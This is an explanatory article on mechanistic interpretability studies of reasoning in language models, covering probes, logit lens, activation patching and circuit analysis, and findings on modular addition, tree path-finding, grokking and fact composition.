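# Mechanistic Interpretability Studies of Reasoning in Large Language Models

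## Reasoning tasks, transformers and the methods for looking inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining the computations inside them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They add numbers, draw conclusions from premises and answer questions that require two or three facts. Research on their reasoning tries to identify which internal computations produce the answers.

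Answers alone cannot settle this, because many procedures can give the same output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial). A person would probably add in the ordinary way and then adjust the result. A small network trained on the task learned to get the same answers with a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

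A model can also get the right answer without doing the reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might first retrieve "Texas" and then "Austin", or it might produce "Austin" because the two city names often occur together. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) review a good deal of evidence for such shortcuts in *Opening the Black Box*. In one arithmetic study they cite, models treated operations as if their order did not matter, which worked on problems written to a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Shuffling is a useful behavioural test, but it catches only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for, and behavioural tests cannot distinguish two procedures that agree on every test input.

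Pan and colleagues also distinguish implicit reasoning, where the model reasons internally and outputs only the answer, from explicit reasoning, where it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Researchers can read these steps, but the steps might not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Kinds of reasoning

Neuroscience, philosophy and AI have no agreed list of the kinds of reasoning. *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a pragmatic list of eight types, based on AI benchmarks and distinctions from cognitive neuroscience.

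| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Drawing a conclusion that the premises entail | All cats are mammals and Tom is a cat, so Tom is a mammal |
| Causal | Connecting causes with effects | The pipe burst and flooded the street, so closing the valve will stop the flood |
| Compositional | Building a complex structure from simple parts, or taking one apart | Turning "jump twice, then turn left" into jump, jump, left |
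| Abductive | Finding the best explanation on incomplete information | My lawn is wet and the neighbour's is dry, so the sprinkler probably ran |
| Mathematical and arithmetic | Numerical operations and symbolic problem solving | 36 + 59 = 95 |
| Analogical and inductive | Using past cases to solve a new one | Hot is to cold as tall is to short |
| Geometric and spatial | Working with shapes, positions and relations in space | The cup is left of the plate and the plate left of the jug, so the cup is left of the jug |
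| Meta-reasoning | Assessing one's own knowledge or spotting errors in one's own reasoning | Declining to give the birthday of a person one has never heard of |

The types of reasoning overlap. The problem about the cup and the jug is spatial, but its conclusion also follows deductively. Hoveyda and colleagues put multi-hop questions (those that require chaining several facts, like the one about Dallas) under deduction, though these questions could equally be called compositional. The researchers say that their list is incomplete and that tasks such as question answering often mix causal, commonsense, spatial and compositional elements. A benchmark's label is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside a model that solves it. To investigate whether different types of reasoning use different internal mechanisms, researchers measure how much the components behind two tasks overlap.

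### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in each layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

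after attention = residual stream + output of the attention heads

after the MLP = after attention + output of the MLP

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. One set of weights in each head determines which positions it attends to, by scoring how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and another set determines what it copies from them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The heads that copy the missing name to the end of the sentence placed on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, here "Mary".

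The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token position separately and consists of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's value. The activation of any component is the vector it produces for one input at one token position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

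Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, so researchers can split a final logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. The number of layers is fixed, which also fixes the number of successive rounds of computation before the next token. Pan and colleagues cite proofs and experiments that tie the number of implicit reasoning steps to a model's depth. A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps, because each token it writes becomes part of its input.

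### Reading activations

Hoveyda and colleagues divide the methods into observational and interventional, following Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Observational methods do not change the model's computation.

The oldest of these methods is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a model's activations. To test whether a model tracks a running total, for example, they run the model on many problems, record the activations at one layer, label each one with the true total, and train the probe on part of the data. High accuracy on the rest shows that the total can be decoded at that layer. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information becomes available.

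A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a classifier can find a correlate of almost anything in them. A powerful enough probe can even compute the quantity itself from other information in the activations, so researchers usually use only linear probes and run controls. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should only generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. Probes also detect only properties that researchers have defined and labelled in advance.

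The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the model's output layer to an activation from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens that score highest. If "Texas" tops the list at a middle layer on the Dallas question, that suggests it is an intermediate answer. The same calculation applied to the output of a single head or MLP is called logit attribution. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often roughly true of the residual stream but less reliable for the outputs of components within a layer. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, it also captures only the direct effect of an activation on the output. An activation that matters because a later layer transforms it can look like noise.

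### Changing activations

The simplest intervention for testing whether a component matters is ablation. Researchers remove the component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then check whether the model's answer gets worse. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because it may not amount to "no information" for later layers.

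Ablation is also imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component that handles any one of these facts may ruin the answer, and the experimenter cannot tell which fact the component handled.

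Activation patching changes one thing at a time. It uses a matched pair of prompts that differ in one detail and so have different correct answers. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs:

1. The clean run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher saves the activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. The corrupted run, on "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run, again on "The Colosseum is in", but with one component's activation overwritten by the one saved from the clean run.

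If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The comparison does not detect what the prompts share, such as the language and the grammar.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". To compare components and prompts, researchers normalise it:

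patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run, "Rome" is about 7 times as likely as "Paris" in the corrupted run, and "Paris" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome" after the patch. The patch therefore flips the answer with a score of only 0.5, and in this example any score above one third would be enough. Scores can be negative when a component works against the correct answer, and Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because raw probability can miss such components.

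A patching result always depends on the pair of prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the names but keeping the sentence pattern traces where the model represents the names. Swapping only the first two names moves "Mary" without changing the answer, so it traces position instead. The method of corrupting the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the key words and replacing them with similar words can lead to different components being identified as important.

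The direction of the patch also matters. The three runs above patch clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. The reverse experiment patches corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". Corrupting parts of the clean run instead identifies the head, the neuron and both words. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would therefore find the neuron but miss the components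 it depends on.

Breaking generally finds every part when all the parts are needed together, while restoring finds every part when any one of them is enough. Real models contain both arrangements. Some also have backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

Path patching confines a change to the connection between two chosen components, whereas ordinary patching lets it spread to everything downstream. In the Nobel example, path patching can show that "Peace" matters as an input to the neuron, not to the head. Unlike ordinary patching, it can also distinguish a component that affects the output only through a second component from one that has its own effect, which the second amplifies.

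All of this is slow, since every patch takes a fresh run of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all components at once, from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the calculation of gradients that training also uses. A gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation changes, so

estimated effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

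where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A model with 1,000 heads would need 1,000 patched runs, and attribution patching replaces them with three passes. The price is that the formula treats the network's response as a straight line. Where the response bends, the estimate can be far off. One variant averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and researchers generally check the top candidates with real patches.

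### From components to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In the usual method for finding one, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a dataset, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and use patching or attribution patching to discard the connections that do not matter for the task. They then work out what each remaining part does by forming and testing hypotheses by hand. The ACDC algorithm automates the discarding, but the interpretation is much harder to automate.

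Researchers commonly judge the resulting circuit by three criteria. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Minimality is whether every part of the circuit is needed, and completeness is whether the circuit includes every part that matters. Causal scrubbing, a stricter check, generalises path patching so that researchers can test a hypothesis about any connection in the network.

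Heads and neurons are hard to interpret as parts of a circuit because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature represents one thing. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

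### Three claims that need different evidence

Studies of reasoning make claims of three strengths: that a quantity can be decoded from a model's activations, that a component affects the answer, and that the model runs a described algorithm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects these claims to the ladder of causation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up.

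An invented example shows how easily one can confuse the claims that a value can be read from a model's activations, that a component affects its answer, and that the model follows a particular algorithm. A model answers 14 to "(3 + 4) × 2", and the hypothesis is that it adds first and then doubles. A probe reads 7 from the residual stream, but the model may not have computed that sum. If the stream holds 3 and 4 separately, a linear probe can add them itself. Next, a researcher patches one component with its activation from "(5 + 4) × 2", and the answer changes to 18. This shows that the component affects the answer, but not that the model adds before doubling. A model that doubled each number and then added 6 + 8 would also give 18 if the patch changed the 6 to 10.

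A better test of the two explanations is to patch from "(5 + 2) × 2", where the sum is still 7. If the component holds the sum, the answer should stay at 14. If it holds the first number doubled, the answer should again become 18. Claims about algorithms need experiments like this, where the candidate algorithms would produce different answers, although the results can rule out only the alternatives that researchers have considered.

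Researchers disagree about how much patching proves. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring an activation as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and breaking it as a test of whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. They hold that a patch that shifts the average output over a set of prompts establishes sufficiency under the tested conditions, but that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input and requires assumptions about what stays fixed. They still regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between sufficiency and necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda's less strict reading is enough for most of the findings on reasoning, provided that evidence that a component matters on the tested prompts is not treated as proof that it is the mechanism.

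That slide seems common, at least in wording. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. A typical case is a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". Language models did the coding and agreed with one another only moderately. The coding scheme also counts "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness, even where the phrase may simply refer to the circuit that was found. Recoding such conventional phrases lowered the share to 47.0%. The figure measures phrasing, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the findings are wrong.

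### Which tasks and methods researchers had covered by 2025

Hoveyda and colleagues also tabulated earlier interpretability work on reasoning, classifying it by technique and task. Their table has 21 entries for 17 papers because some papers used several techniques.

| Technique | Entries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 9 | Multi-hop and multiple-choice questions, mathematics, logic, binding objects, symbolic multi-step problems |
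| Probing | 5 | Mathematics and logic with images, multi-step problems, world models |
| Logit lens | 3 | Multi-hop questions, questions about images |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1 | Chain of thought |
| Logit attribution | 1 | Multiple-choice questions |
| Attribution patching | 1 | Mathematics, compositionality, world models |
| Causal scrubbing | 1 | Symbolic multi-step problems |

Activation patching and probing make up two thirds of the entries. Mathematics and multi-step questions or problems recur in the table, but four of the eight reasoning types have no entry of their own: abductive, analogical, spatial and meta-reasoning. Causal reasoning appears at most indirectly, through world models. About a third of the papers deal with images, usually alongside text, and none deal with audio or video.

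The table comes from a short research proposal and is not presented as a full census, so the exact counts mean little. The skew is still plausible. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study. Arithmetic suits patching very well because changing one digit gives a matched prompt with a known wrong answer. It is much harder to write a pair of prompts that differ in a single detail of an abductive inference.

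Coverage has grown since then, most visibly for written reasoning, which had a single entry in 2025. Four of the seven research questions in the survey by Pan and colleagues concern chains of thought. Another survey from January 2026, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, covers only large reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. It reviews work on how training shapes these models, how they behave while reasoning and how they fail, and concludes that researchers have not yet fully moved from describing the models to understanding them systematically.

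## Small transformers trained on a single reasoning task

The most complete explanations of reasoning in transformers come from small models that researchers train from scratch on one task. Researchers choose a task with known solution methods, so they have candidate algorithms in mind before they examine the model. They also generate the training data, so they can test the model on problems they excluded from it, whose answers the model cannot have memorised. Some of these models are small enough for researchers to examine every weight and run every possible input.

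### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

The Fourier method that the model learned has three steps:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle.
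2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using the trigonometric identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p.

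For a twelve-hour dial and k = 1, each step of the dial is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the model starts from the angles 270° and 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the dial. The scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
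|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency is not enough in practice, because the best wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The trained model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

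Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing parts of the model with the formulas. Sums of the five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and substituting the formula for those neurons raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The formulas fitted the remaining 79 neurons less well, so even this explanation has some gaps.

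The model soon got every training problem right, but its accuracy on the test problems stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the model. The model memorised the training answers until about epoch 1,400. The wave mechanism grew between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, with no visible effect on test performance. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the models did not grok.

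*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a very different kind of network, an image generator that does modular addition on pictures, and finds that it combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities. However, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related mathematical operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

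### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn more than one method for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the clock, and found that some networks use a different one, which they call the pizza.

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2, and since 30° and 210° are opposite directions, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. So are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. The scores differ by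 one factor:

clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5. It is 0 for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other on the dial. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so all the answers tie. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but numbers that are nearly opposite cause a similar problem. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

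The design of a network influences which algorithm it learns. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock, and one with constant attention learned the pizza. When the researchers blended the two designs in varying proportions, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock.

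The clock and pizza methods can both give perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a network uses. Fitting a formula to the logits can also mislead. When one circle was isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock method might have accepted 75% as a rough match.

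These two methods account for only a minority of the networks in this sample, even though the task is the best understood in the field. By the researchers' fairly strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles at all. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

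### Finding a path in a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that requires several deductive steps, unlike modular addition, which takes one operation. The model receives a list of the edges in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal node and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. They trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on 150,000 random trees. It produced the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

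Suppose that the root R leads to A and B, A leads to C, and C leads to the goal G. Starting from R, the model has to choose between A and B without knowing which branch contains G. Starting from G there is nothing to choose, because every node has only one parent. The model works backwards in this way, which is known as backward chaining:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the parent in each connection to the position of the child. The position of G in the list now also holds C. The model also copies the goal to the final position in the prompt.
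2. In the second layer, the head at the final position looks for the connection that ends in G and copies its parent, C.
3. In the third layer, the head does the same for C and finds A. In the fourth it finds R, so the model knows that the next step from R is A.

These heads, which the researchers call deduction heads, climb one level per layer. The number of layers therefore limits the model's implicit reasoning, and a six-layer model can climb only five levels before producing its next token.

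For longer paths, the model also uses token positions that hold nothing it still needs, such as commas. The researchers call these register tokens. At each one, the model climbs from a node other than the goal, even before it has read the goal. The last layers then join these partial paths to the one that starts at the goal. If this is still not enough, the model falls back on a one-step lookahead, in which heads in the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children relative to those of leaves, the nodes with no children. This is a sensible guess because a child that is a leaf cannot lead to a more distant goal.

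The evidence for these steps comes from different methods, including probes, which showed where information was available. After the first layer, a linear probe could read a whole connection from the child's position with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines precision and recall), but scored only 0.19 from the parent's position. Other probes read the partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93, and the current node's children from the final position after the last layer with a score of 0.98.

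Patching showed that the model also uses this information at the register tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at those positions with activations from another tree. The predictions did not change when the goal was up to four steps away and barely changed at five, but they changed substantially on longer paths. This would be expected if the model needs the partial paths only after ordinary backward chaining reaches its limit. The lookahead also contributed to the predictions on longer paths.

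Neither method tests whether a head in a given layer holds the particular node that the explanation assigns to it. Causal scrubbing does. It replaces an activation with one from a different input on which, according to the hypothesis, the activation should carry the same information. Unlike ordinary patching, it keeps the supposedly relevant information the same, changes the rest, and checks that performance survives:

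performance recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss)

If the model's loss is 0.1, random guessing gives 3.5 and scrubbing gives 0.3, then the recovered share is (0.3 − 3.5)/(0.1 − 3.5) = 0.94. Under the hypothesis for the tree model, the third-layer head, for example, writes the node two steps above the goal. To test this with causal scrubbing, the researchers replaced that head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node two steps above its goal. Swaps of this kind recovered close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the hypothesis still held for the first four layers but failed for the last two, where the heads do something else.

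### Combining and comparing stored facts

The tree model's prompt contains all the facts it needs. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied facts that a model has to store in its weights. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from pairs of them. One task was composition, as in combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The other was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older from their ages.

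The tests for both tasks covered new conclusions from facts that had already been combined in other ways in the training data. They also covered conclusions from isolated facts, which appeared in the training data but were never combined with other facts.

On composition, the model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions from familiar facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. It still could not combine isolated facts after 2 million steps. On comparison, the model also generalised late, but it succeeded with isolated facts too.

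The circuits explain the difference. The researchers found them with the logit lens and causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In the composition task, the lower layers look up the first fact and find the bridge entity, Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact, her year of birth. A transformer's layers have separate weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Training leads them to store a fact only if it is the second step in some training example. Isolated facts never are, so the model stores them only in the lower layers. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compare them. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores isolated facts in the same place as the others.

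Wang and colleagues also propose that generalisation comes late because weight decay favours, in the long run, the solution that stores fewer items. In one set-up with 40,000 facts and about 342,000 training conclusions, memorising everything means storing about 382,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000. As this explanation predicts, the model generalised faster when the data contained more conclusions per fact, and adding data without changing that ratio made no difference. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data, so the long delay is not inevitable.

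*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended this set-up and found a third stage of learning. The model first memorised, then generalised to new combinations of familiar facts, and later learned to use an isolated fact as the first step, as long as the second step was familiar. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step. Wang and colleagues had missed the third stage because their tests took both steps from isolated facts. The two results are consistent, since the lower layers hold the isolated facts and the upper layers do not. The third stage was sensitive to the mix of facts. It appeared when 80% were familiar and 20% isolated, but not with a split of 50/50 or 30/70.

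Ye and colleagues also give an example of why reading an intermediate answer from a model's activations doesn't show that the model can use it. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity from a middle layer 92% of the time while the model was still only memorising. To find out when the model could use it, they moved the activation from one question to another. If an activation from "Barack's wife's year of birth" stands for Michelle, inserting it into "Anna's boss's home town" should produce Michelle's home town. This almost never worked during memorisation, but it began to work once the model generalised, mainly in the middle layers.

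The change in between was that the model represented the bridge entity more consistently across questions. Activations for the same entity came to point in similar directions, so the later layers could treat them alike. Ye and colleagues regard this clustering as necessary for generalisation. They don't regard it as sufficient, because in larger models and on three-step questions it appeared well before the model could answer. The evidence that it is necessary is mostly that clustering and generalisation rise together, which is weaker evidence than intervening on the clustering would provide.

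Researchers disagree about how important grokking is. Wang and colleagues think that the model mostly memorises conclusions directly at first and builds the second step later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. It also reports that a model can grok without reasoning through the generalising circuit, or acquire the circuit without grokking. Because these experiments used a transformer that shares weights between layers, and so doesn't need a second copy of the facts, they may not overturn Wang and colleagues' account for ordinary transformers.

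### Tracking changes and writing down steps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave models a version of the shell game in which several objects change places repeatedly and the model predicts where each one ends up. They trained some models from scratch on this task and fine-tuned pretrained language models on it. A transformer has too few layers to apply the rearrangements in a long sequence one after another.

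The researchers considered four algorithms and found that models learned one of two. The associative algorithm merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merges the results in the same way. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. The parity-associative algorithm first narrows down the possible answers. Any rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and the count of odd ones determines whether the final arrangement is odd or even. With three objects, this reduces the six possible arrangements to three. The model then uses the associative method to choose among them. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, models learn at least two solutions to the same task, and here both suit a network that can do many operations at once but few in succession.

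A model that writes out its steps can work sequentially. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) used a similarly controlled setting and observed attention heads that specialise in repeating a step. According to Pan and colleagues, these iteration heads carry the interim result forward by attending to what the model has just written, as when a model reads "Step 4" and produces "Step 5". Cabannes and colleagues also measured how far the skill transfers from one task to another. In principle, writing out steps should also help with the composition problem, because once "Michelle" is a token in the text, the second lookup can start again in the lowest layers, which hold the isolated facts.

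### Limits of the design

These detailed explanations are limited to models trained on a single task. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and its training data may contain shortcuts that a researcher would have removed. The work is also hard to scale. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual analysis for a single layer, and their measures of progress apply only to the task they studied. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the tree's connections from the leaves up to the root, and they say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms. Ye and colleagues also call their findings preliminary guidance.

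The small models are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses, only some of which hold for pretrained models. Like the small models, pretrained models represent numbers partly with sines and cosines, but they solve logic problems differently from three-layer transformers trained only on logic.

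## Decoding reasoning steps with probes

Pretrained language models are too large for the weight-by-weight analysis that worked on small transformers, but researchers can still train probes on them, because this requires only recorded activations and labels. To study reasoning with probes, researchers first choose a quantity that a step-by-step solution would produce along the way. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses three: how many brackets are still open in a bracket-matching task, whether the conclusion of a logic problem is true, and whether a step in a maths problem adds, subtracts or multiplies.

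Researchers label the activation at the end of each written step with the true value of the quantity they are looking for, then train a separate linear probe for each layer. If accuracy stays low in the early layers and climbs between, say, layers 10 and 15, the quantity becomes linearly readable in those layers. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

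### Recovering a reasoning tree from attention

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models work through a problem or recall memorised answers. They represented the correct solution to each problem as a tree, with the starting statements as leaves and the later steps above them. They then tried to recover the tree from the model's attention patterns (the weights that its heads place on earlier tokens) rather than from its activations.

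They used three tasks:

- **Finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers.** The leaves are the k smallest numbers and the root is the answer. GPT-2 could not do this task, so they fine-tuned a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8.
- **ProofWriter.** The model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a further statement is true. Hou and colleagues kept only problems that need at most one inference, about 70% of the dataset.
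- **The AI2 Reasoning Challenge.** These are multiple-choice questions from school science exams, about 1,000 of which have annotated trees.

For the second and third tasks, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, with four worked examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned a copy on ProofWriter.

LLaMA computes millions of attention weights on a 100-token prompt, so Hou and colleagues kept only the attention from the last token, averaged it over the heads in each layer and treated each statement as one unit. Their probe, MechanisticProbe, first classifies each statement as useful or useless for the answer, then predicts the height of each useful statement in the tree. Both stages use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a statement the most common label among the training examples with the most similar attention. This classifier has no weights to train, which limits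 how much of the task it can learn by itself.

The score compares the result with that of the same probe on a randomly initialised model:

score = (F1 − F1 on random model) / (1 − F1 on random model)

For the second-smallest number, the first stage had an F1 score of 0.968 on the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.486 on the random model. The normalized score is therefore (0.968 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486) = 0.94.

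| Model and task | Model's accuracy | Stage 1: useful statements | Stage 2: place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, before fine-tuning | 0% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, after fine-tuning | 98.2% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
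| LLaMA, science questions with one inference | 56.3% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The fine-tuned LLaMA answers every ProofWriter problem correctly, so it presumably finds the useful statements, yet the probe scores only 0.17 at identifying them. One possible reason is that averaging over heads, which Hou and colleagues list as a limitation, hides a single head that selects the statements. On the science questions, the probe identifies the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA often gets the answer wrong.

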